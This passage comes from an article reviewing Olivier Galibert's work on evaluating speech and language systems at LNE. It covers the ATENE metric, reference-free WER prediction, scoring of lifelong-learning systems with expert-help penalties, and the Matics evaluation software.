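ATENE beat WER clearly and NE-WER by a smaller margin. Each correlation came from ranking only six transcripts and was very imprecise, so the group averaged over broadcasts and entity systems. The classifier was also trained on data of the same kind as the test data, which is favourable for any metric.

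### Which errors to fix first

A single score does little to help an engineer improve a system. In *Generating Task-Pertinent sorted Error Lists for Speech Recognition* (2016), Galibert, Ben Jannet and colleagues used ATENE to rank individual errors. They took each error the recognisers had made, such as dropping the word "à", and introduced it alone into the exact transcript at every place it had occurred. They then added up the changes in ATENE. They had to redo the calculation only for words near the error, because the classifier uses at most two words on either side.

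The resulting list bore little relation to one ordered by frequency, the order implied by WER. For the ten worst errors, the average correlation between the two was 0.10. Each metric gave much the same list for all the recognisers, with average correlations of 0.96 for WER and 0.85 for ATENE, so the difference was not due to one recogniser.

The most frequent deletion was the pronoun "il" ("he" or "it"), but it came only 873rd in ATENE's ranking of errors of all kinds, because losing it hardly affects entities. The most harmful deletion was "à" ("in" or "to"). In the ETAPE reference, 68% of its occurrences come just before an entity, so it is a strong clue that one follows. The most harmful insertion was "dix" ("ten"), which almost always creates a false amount or date but ranked below 600th by frequency. The most harmful substitution was "deux" ("two") for "de" ("of"), which can split a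 long entity or create a false number.

These tiny words are hard to recognise in fast speech, and Galibert and colleagues doubted that anyone could correct the errors in the recogniser. They suggested making the entity system more tolerant instead, for example by adding rules for a missing "à". They left testing this for later, so the list shows which errors ATENE scores as serious, with a plausible linguistic reason for each, but not how much handling them would help.

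*Investigating the Effect of ASR Tuning on Named Entity Recognition* (Ben Jannet, Galibert and colleagues, 2017) came closer to a practical test by tuning a speech recogniser for targets other than WER. A recogniser weighs the sound of a word against a language model's estimate of how likely the word is in its context, and engineers usually set the balance to minimise WER. Choosing the settings by their effect on entity recognition lowered the entity error rate by more than one percentage point, and choosing them by ATENE lowered it by more than 0.75 points. Both methods gave more weight to the language model and made WER locally worse.

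The gains are small, but they are better evidence for ATENE than the correlations, because the group changed the recogniser and entity recognition improved. A developer who already has the final entity system can do slightly better by tuning on its results than with ATENE, so ATENE is for developers who do not have that system or who expect customers to use several entity systems.

### Does the metric depend too much on its model?

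WER needs only two texts, so anyone can recompute it and use it for dictation, subtitles or search. An ATENE score also depends on a definition of entities and on a particular classifier. Two laboratories with different classifiers cannot compare their scores, and a recogniser that works well for finding entities might be poor for another task.

The 2015 paper partly addresses this. Adding word endings or parts of speech to the classifier barely changed the average correlation, which stayed between 0.69 and 0.71. ATENE also worked well for an entity system made entirely of hand-written rules, so its statistical classifier did not seem to favour statistical systems. But only one of the recognisers produced capital letters, and a classifier that used them favoured that recogniser's transcript. As the table shows, using capitals improved the prediction for entity system 3, which seems to rely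 on them, but ruined it for system 1. A developer who picked the wrong version of the classifier could buy the wrong recogniser.

Galibert, Camelin and colleagues tested the dependence directly in 2016 by applying ATENE to a new task. They used MEDIA, a collection of 1,257 French dialogues in which people ask about or book hotels through a person they believe is a machine. A system has to mark concepts in each request, such as a room, a price limit or a currency. The researchers ran one recogniser with six settings on the test dialogues, giving WERs from 25.3% to 27.5%, and ranked the results by concept errors.

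WER already predicted this ranking well, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.837. (Kendall's correlation counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order.) ATENE reached 0.858 with a classifier trained on the hotel dialogues and 0.840 with one trained on Quaero's named entities. The confidence intervals all ran from roughly 0.6 to 1, so these differences don't mean much. The Quaero classifier seems to have done about as well as WER, though Galibert and colleagues concluded that a classifier from another task does not give a reasonable correlation. On either reading, building the Quaero classifier brought no benefit.

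The advantage may have shrunk because nearly every word matters in a hotel booking. In the paper's example, "yes, er, the hotel whose price does not exceed a hundred and ten euros", only "er" and "whose" belong to no concept. Almost any wrong word is therefore harmful, so counting wrong words works. ATENE is more useful for broadcasts, where most words are outside entities.

None of the papers solves the problem of comparing scores across uses. They present ATENE as a way to choose a recogniser for a known purpose, which does not require that comparison. A public campaign with many kinds of users would still have to publish WER alongside ATENE.

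### Predicting WER without a reference

All these metrics need a reference transcript, which is slow and expensive to produce by hand. Zied Elloumi, who worked at LNE and at a computer science laboratory in Grenoble, tried to predict WER without a reference. His collaborators were Galibert, Kahn, and Laurent Besacier and Benjamin Lecouteux of the Grenoble laboratory. Such predictions could let a broadcaster estimate how badly a recogniser would do on a new type of programme before paying for transcripts.

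Elloumi, Besacier and colleagues (2018), in *ASR Performance Prediction on Unseen Broadcast Programs Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used recordings from Quaero, ETAPE, REPERE and the ESTER campaigns. They built a French recogniser from 100 hours of broadcast news and ran it on other recordings, using about 90 hours to train a predictor of its WER and 9 hours to test it. None of the test programmes appeared in the training data, and they were harder to recognise, with an average WER of 31.2% against 22.3% for the training data. They computed the true WERs with LNE's scoring tools, which Galibert had described in a 2013 paper on overlapping speech.

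The predictor is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along its input to detect local patterns. One branch processes the recogniser's transcript, with each word represented by 100 numbers, and the other processes up to six seconds of raw sound. The network doesn't use the recogniser's internal calculations, so it could work with a commercial recogniser. It assigns a probability to each of six error levels (0, 25, 50, 75, 100 and 150%), and the prediction is the average of these levels, weighted by their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for 0%, 0.3 for 25% and 0.2 for 50% give a predicted WER of 17.5%.

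On single utterances, the network's predictions were off by 19.2 percentage points on average, compared with 22.0 for the best existing method, a regression on hand-designed features. Adding sound to the transcript reduced the network's error from 21.5 points to 19.2 but made almost no difference to the regression.

An average error of 19 points is far too large to judge one sentence. Over many utterances, though, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel:

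| WER on the test programmes | Prepared speech | Spontaneous speech | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 21.5% | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| Predicted by the network | 18.9% | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Predicted by the regression | 22.1% | 28.7% | 25.8% |

The regression was closer on prepared speech, but its predictions clustered around the average of the training data, so it badly underestimated the errors in spontaneous speech. The network predicted too few errors for both. A broadcaster could use it to predict that a debate will be much harder to transcribe than a news bulletin. However, its overall error of nearly four points is larger than the gap between some of the recognisers in ETAPE, so it could not replace a reference transcript in a competition. All the transcripts came from one recogniser, so the results do not show whether the network would work for another.

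In a second paper, *Analyzing Learned Representations of a Deep ASR Performance Prediction Model*, Elloumi, Besacier and colleagues (2018) examined what the network had learned. They trained small classifiers on the outputs of its inner layers to predict facts about each utterance that the network had not been given. Using the combined layers, a classifier could tell spontaneous from prepared speech about 70% of the time and native from non-native speakers about 65%, against 50% by chance. It could pick the right programme out of five for up to 57% of the utterances in the development data, against 20% by chance. The transcript was more informative than the sound, even about accent.

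This shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it to predict errors. The team therefore tried training the network to predict the style, accent and programme along with the WER. The best single version reduced the average error only from 19.24 to 19.14 points, and some versions did worse. Averaging the predictions of all the versions reduced the error to 18.87, but averaging several networks often helps regardless of what they have learned.

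Work on the problem continues. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025), which concerns estimating such metrics, cites Elloumi's first paper.

### WER today

Recognisers have improved greatly since ETAPE, where the WERs in Galibert's error-ranking study ranged from 22% to 37%, but their remaining errors still make entities harder to recognise. In *End-to-end model for named entity recognition from speech without paired training data*, Mdhaffar, Duret and colleagues (2022) tested a French recogniser with a WER of only 8.6% on Quaero recordings. The entity error rate was 30.0% on exact transcripts and 40.2% on automatic ones. They also built a single network that turns speech directly into text with the entities marked. Its entity error rate was 39.1%, which fell to 34.1% when it was trained with real recordings with annotated entities. ATENE is less useful for such a system, because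 there is no separate recogniser to choose or tune.

WER is still the usual measure, often reported with a score for the final task. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) lists the WERs of eleven recognisers next to the accuracy of emotion recognition from their transcripts. Accuracy generally rose as WER fell, from 52.8% at a WER of 40.3% to 63.0% at 12.3%. But a recogniser with a WER of 27.0% led to an accuracy of 59.5%, higher than the 57.4% from one with a WER of 21.9%.

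Other researchers compare metrics with human judgement. Bañeras-Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2023) built *HATS*, a French dataset for testing whether metrics rate transcripts as people do. In 2026, the best large language models chose the same transcript as people in 92–94% of cases, compared with 63% for WER. As with ATENE, scores from a language model depend on the particular model used, so two laboratories can compare their scores only if both use the same one.

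## Testing systems that keep learning, and his present role

The systems in Quaero, ETAPE and REPERE did not change during the test, so each score described its system permanently. From 2019 Galibert also worked on lifelong learning systems, which keep adapting their models to new data after deployment. The first paper on lifelong learning in the bibliography *Olivier Galibert* is about dialogue systems.

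A fixed test set suits these systems badly. Suppose a system has an error rate of 15% and then learns from a month of new broadcasts, so that the 15% is out of date. Testing it again on the same data would give a current figure, but would not show whether the system had kept up with new voices and subjects. The figure would also leave out the work of anyone who had corrected the system during the month.

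### Counting human help as errors

Prokopalo, Meignier and colleagues proposed a general method for such tests in *Evaluation of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2020). Yevhenii Prokopalo was a doctoral student of Anthony Larcher at LIUM, the computer science laboratory of Le Mans University, and Galibert was the co-author from LNE. They started from the problem that a system's owner usually has to pay a machine learning specialist to retrain it when its training data no longer match the world. It may be cheaper to let the system adapt with help from someone who knows the subject, such as an archivist who recognises politicians' voices. The system can ask this expert questions (active learning), or the expert can correct its output without being asked (interactive learning).

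The expert's time is a cost, and a system that needs constant help should not beat one that manages alone. Evaluators could count clicks or seconds, but these depend on the interface. Prokopalo and colleagues instead expressed the cost in the same unit as the score:

S_pen = S_adapt + (S_imp − S_cor)

S_adapt is the error rate of the final output, after the system has learned from the expert's help. S_cor is the error rate of the original output with only the expert's corrections pasted in. S_imp is the error rate of the original output if everything in the corrected part were wrong. S_imp minus S_cor is therefore the share of the score that the expert's work covers.

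A 100-word transcript with 20 errors has an error rate of 20%. If the expert rewrites a ten-word sentence containing four of them, S_cor is 16%. If all ten words were wrong, S_imp would be 26%, so the penalty for the help is the 10-point difference. If the system only copies the correction, its final score is 16 + 10 = 26%, worse than the 20% it would have scored without help. If it also learns from the correction and fixes eight more errors elsewhere, its score is 8 + 10 = 18%, better than without help.

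In general, a system that only copies the correction ends up with S_imp, which can never be better than its original score. To improve on that score, it must generalise from what it has learned, and it must generalise better when the expert corrects something that was already mostly right. A system that wastes questions on things it already knows does especially badly.

The paper's example uses BLEU, a metric that compares a machine translation with a human one by counting the sequences of one to four words they share. A higher score is better, so the penalty is subtracted. Ten sentences score 25.81 at first, and correcting one of them carries a penalty of 4.71 points. An adapted system with a raw score of 32.25 gets 27.54 after the penalty, while one that only copies the correction gets 24.99. Prokopalo and colleagues made up the adapted output by hand, so the example only illustrates the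 arithmetic.

The method cannot handle every kind of help. If an expert says only "that is the wrong speaker", there is no correction to paste in and so no S_cor to compute. The penalty also depends on how much material the expert corrects, not on how hard the work is. Identifying an obscure voice in a three-second clip may take an hour but add almost nothing to the penalty, while confirming the name of a famous speaker in a long speech is easy but adds a lot. To make tests repeatable, a program that looks up answers in the reference must take the expert's place, and all competitors must be tested with the same program.

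### Scoring old and new data

Learning new things can make a system worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This may not matter to a broadcaster that indexes today's programmes, but it will matter to an archive that still receives recordings from ten years ago.

Prokopalo and colleagues left this choice to the user. The system processes dated material in order and produces a new version of its model after each batch. The evaluators freeze that version and run it on separate test data from every date so far. The user sets a weight for each date, and the version's score is the weighted sum of its error rates.

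Suppose a model has error rates of 30% on data from 2010, 20% on 2012 and 10% on 2014. Equal weights give an average of 20%. A user who cares mostly about recent data might choose weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which give 15%. A user who wants above all to preserve performance on old data might reverse those weights, which gives 25%. Different weights could easily change which of two systems ranks higher, so competitors need to know the weights in advance. Prokopalo and colleagues concede that choosing them takes a good understanding of both the subject and the metric.

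### ALLIES: sixteen years of voices

The European research project ALLIES, whose partners included LIUM, LNE and the Swiss research institute Idiap, prepared tests of this kind for speaker diarization and machine translation. Galibert co-authored the participants' guides for both tests, *The ALLIES Evaluation* (Larcher, Galibert and colleagues, 2020) and *Lifelong Learning for Machine Translation Evaluation Plan* (Barrault, Costa-Jussa and colleagues, 2020). Teams had to upload their programs to Idiap's BEAT platform because the simulated expert had to interact with a running system. In QAst, teams had only sent in their answers.

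For diarization, LIUM's *ALLIES Evaluation for Autonomous Speaker Diarization Systems* describes an exchange with the simulated user that ends when the output is perfect or after a maximum number of rounds. The final score is the average of the files' penalised scores, weighted by file length. This scoring is simpler than the 2020 proposal because it has no weights for old and new data.

*Towards Lifelong Human Assisted Speaker Diarization* (Shamsi, Larcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which extend the ESTER, ETAPE and REPERE collections. The corpus has 1,008 French radio and television programmes from 1998 to 2014, with 328 hours of annotated recordings and 5,901 speakers. On average, 49% of the speakers in a programme have already appeared in an earlier one, so a system can reuse information from earlier programmes. The team split the corpus by date, using programmes from before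 18 October 2010 for training, the next 16 months for development and the rest for the final test.

They also tested how much an expert's answers help. A diarization system groups stretches of speech that seem to come from the same person. An added program picked out the most uncertain groupings and played the expert two clips to judge whether they had the same speaker. It then merged or split groups based on the answer. In the setting that required the least from the expert, it stopped as soon as the expert confirmed one of the system's decisions. Each question added four seconds of error time to the penalised score, a simpler rule than the 2020 formula.

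The team tried this on two versions of a system called Evallies, which represent voices in different ways, and on a stronger system, VBxHMM.

| Development data | Evallies, i-vectors | Evallies, x-vectors | VBxHMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarization error rate without help | 17.24% | 16.19% | 11.01% |
| After the expert's answers | 15.66% | 14.75% | 10.60% |
| With the penalty for questions | 16.75% | 15.77% | 11.42% |
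| Questions per hour of audio | 9.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

The expert's help justified the time it took for the two weaker systems but not for the best one, VBxHMM. It lowered VBxHMM's error rate by 0.41 points, or about 15 seconds per hour of audio. At 7.4 questions an hour, the expert would have to answer each in two seconds to break even, which is too little time to listen to two clips and compare them. Part of the problem was the choice of questions. The program measured certainty with a criterion built for Evallies, and only 18% of its questions about VBxHMM's output led to a correction, against 41% for the i-vector system. Perfect relabelling would have reduced VBxHMM's error rate to 6.81%, so better questions could achieve much more.

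The experiment did not test lifelong learning, because Shamsi and colleagues reset the system after every programme, and the expert's answers corrected the output without changing the model. They left adaptation over time for later work.

### Translation: a benchmark with few results

The machine translation test took place in 2020 at WMT, a conference with yearly translation competitions. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Lifelong Learning Machine Translation* (Barrault, Biesialska et al., 2020) presents it as the first benchmark for this purpose. Galibert was again the co-author from LNE. The systems trained first on European Parliament debates and news commentary from 1996 to 2013, with more than 50 million words in each language. They then received untranslated news articles from 2014 one at a time, 176 for English to French and 164 for English to German. They could adapt to each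 article and ask a simulated user to translate difficult sentences.

The published results come only from the organisers' own systems, built at the University of Sheffield and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC). To adapt to an article, these systems picked the training sentences most similar to it and trained a little further on those sentences.

| BLEU (higher is better) | English to French | English to German |
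|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, without adaptation | 25.7 | 15.6 |
| Sheffield, with adaptation | 26.4 | 15.5 |
| UPC, without adaptation | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| UPC, with adaptation | 26.4 | 15.1 |

The changes ranged from −0.1 to +0.7 points. All the scores were more than ten points below those of the systems in the 2014 competition, which were trained on far more data. Barrault and colleagues expected adaptation to help stronger systems about as much, but they did not test this.

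The organisers also built a component that estimated the quality of each translation and sent the sentences it rated worst to the simulated user. They published no penalised scores, so the central idea of the 2020 method, that systems should be penalised for the help they receive, was not tested in translation. Since all the articles came from one year's test set, the task could show little about how a system's performance changes over time.

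### Dialogue systems that learn on the job

A dialogue system has an advantage over a translation system because its users react to its mistakes. *Evaluate On-the-job Learning Dialogue Systems and a Case Study* (2021) describes an attempt to measure how well a system can learn from these reactions. Mathilde Veron, a doctoral student affiliated with both LIMSI and LNE, wrote it with Rosset, Galibert and Guillaume Bernard, who was also at LNE.

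They proposed testing the system on three sets of data after every conversation. The first resembles the initial training data and shows whether the system forgets. The second contains things that users will mention during the test and shows whether it learns. The third contains things that appear in neither of the others and shows whether it can generalise. The method relies on simulated users because real users are too unpredictable for anyone to prepare the second and third sets.

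The team tried this with a system that recommends recipes. The system had to find the concepts in a user's request. In a request for a chocolate birthday cake, for example, "chocolate" is an ingredient, "cake" a type of recipe and "birthday" an event. The system then reported the concepts it had found to the user. If the user carried on, it treated its answer as correct and kept the request as a training example. If the user objected and rephrased the request, it searched its database for the words common to both versions.

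The system stored new words immediately in a short-term memory so that users would not have to repeat a correction. When enough new material had accumulated, it generated 1,000 practice sentences and retrained its model, mixing in old material to prevent forgetting. It retrained more than 300 times over 20,000 simulated dialogues. The scores below are F1, another name for the F-measure. The last row is for the version that replayed old words but not old sentence patterns.

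| F1 score | Like initial training | Met in dialogues | Never met | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dialogues | 99.0 | 89.3 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| With short-term memory only | 98.5 | 91.6 | 67.5 | – |
| With retraining | 99.1 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 37.7 |

On the three generated test sets, the system learned what users mentioned, forgot nothing and generalised slightly. A single test set could not have separated these effects. On 744 real questions about cooking, however, the score started low and rose by only 1.5 points. Two researchers had written the sentence patterns behind all the other data, and real people evidently phrase their questions differently. Even a model trained on all the simulated requests with correct labels scored only 41.2 on the real questions.

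The simulated users were also too helpful. They never gave a wrong correction, and they always objected in the same words, so the system could not miss an objection. Even so, the system could use a rephrased request to label the original in only 0.14% of cases. Nearly everything it learned came from requests it had already understood. Veron and colleagues planned to add users who make mistakes.

### Nine languages in sequence

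Galibert co-authored *Analyzing BERT Cross-lingual Transfer Capabilities in Continual Sequence Labeling* (Coria, Veron and colleagues, 2022) for LNE. The paper is mainly about forgetting. The team used multilingual BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and two tasks, marking details such as cities in flight enquiries and finding named entities in short texts. They taught the model each task in nine languages, one after the other. They measured forgetting as the score in the first language at the end of the sequence minus the score right after learning it. To keep the order of languages from deciding the outcome, they used 54 different sequences and ran each five times.

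On the flight enquiries, the model forgot little. The average change ranged from a gain of 0.3 points for Spanish to a loss of 3.2 for Turkish. On the named entities, it lost between 6.0 points (Dutch) and 17.6 (Chinese), but it retained some of what it had learned. Its score on German entities fell from 64.1 to 50.9, then rose to 65.5 after one more pass through the German training data. Chinese needed five passes to recover fully. Learning earlier languages also helped with later ones. The model scored 84.0 on Turkish flight enquiries when Turkish came last in the sequence, compared with 71.3 when it learned only Turkish.

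Quick recovery is useful only to someone who has kept the old training data, and refreshing every language takes more work as the number of languages grows. More important for evaluators, forgetting did not increase steadily, and on the flight enquiries it was less severe after seven languages than after five. A test at the end of a sequence can therefore mislead, which supports the proposal by Prokopalo and colleagues to score every version of a model. But Coria and colleagues found that a few languages with unusually large gains, mainly Hindi and Turkish, distorted the averages, and they recommended the median. The weighted sum in the 2020 method is a kind of average and could be distorted in the same way.

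### LNE-Visu and Matics

Every new campaign had its own file formats, annotation rules and metrics, so LNE's engineers kept rewriting similar programs. *LNE-Visu* (Bernard, Galibert and colleagues, 2016) presented a first attempt at a common tool. Users could select data from the REPERE, Quaero and ESTER collections, listen to recordings or view summaries, and test whether differences between results were significant.

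LNE-Visu was a prototype for Matics, a free and open-source suite that Galibert, Bernard and colleagues (2018) described in *Matics Software Suite*. The suite's two programs are Datomatic, which imports and organises recordings, texts, references and system outputs, and Evalomatic, which scores the outputs. In 2018 Matics could evaluate speech recognition, named entity recognition, speaker verification and two simpler text-processing tasks. Its metrics included WER, SER and ETER, but not ATENE.

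Evalomatic keeps results in a large table, with one row per word for speech recognition. Users can combine rows to see the score for a speaker, a file or a whole system. The program has to divide total errors by total words, rather than average the error rates. If a system makes 10 errors in a file of 100 words and 270 in a file of 900, the average of the two error rates is 20%, but the true word error rate is 280/1,000, or 28%.

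Users can also check whether one system is better than another or just scored higher by chance. The program compares the two systems' scores on the same items, such as speakers' turns, and computes a p-value. Galibert and colleagues make the common mistake of describing the p-value as the probability that the error rates are in practice identical. It is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good. The calculation is standard, but a user who trusted the description would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

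According to the paper, the early suite's interface was only in French, and the developers did not promise that it was free of bugs. LNE says it intends to extend Matics from language processing to other kinds of AI data.

### Later papers and the present

The most recent papers in Galibert's bibliography cover subjects far from broadcasts and newspapers. *A Textless Metric for Speech-to-Speech Comparison* (2022) is about comparing spoken utterances without transcribing them. A 2023 article in the journal *Sensors* proposes an evaluation protocol for intelligent medical radars, and a 2024 paper presents new datasets for identifying weeds with AI. The last two fit his work at LNE, since one concerns a test procedure and the other test or training data, but the bibliography does not record his share in any of the three.

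The evidence for his present job is LNE's *Intelligence artificielle*, the 2027 sheet for a one-day course, created in 2020, on evaluating AI systems. It lists him among the trainers as an engineer who evaluates the processing of multimedia content. This job title is undated and may be older than the sheet. The other named trainers are Bernard, who is responsible for the course, Agnès Delaborde, an AI expert, and Rémi Régnier, a research engineer. Bernard and Delaborde also co-authored the Matics paper, and Bernard and Régnier co-authored the one on LNE-Visu.

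The morning covers the principles of evaluation, metrics and test data, and participants write an evaluation plan for a real case. The afternoon covers French and European rules and standards for AI and LNE's certification of AI development processes. The sheet does not list which trainer teaches each part, so it is not evidence of Galibert's own views on regulation.
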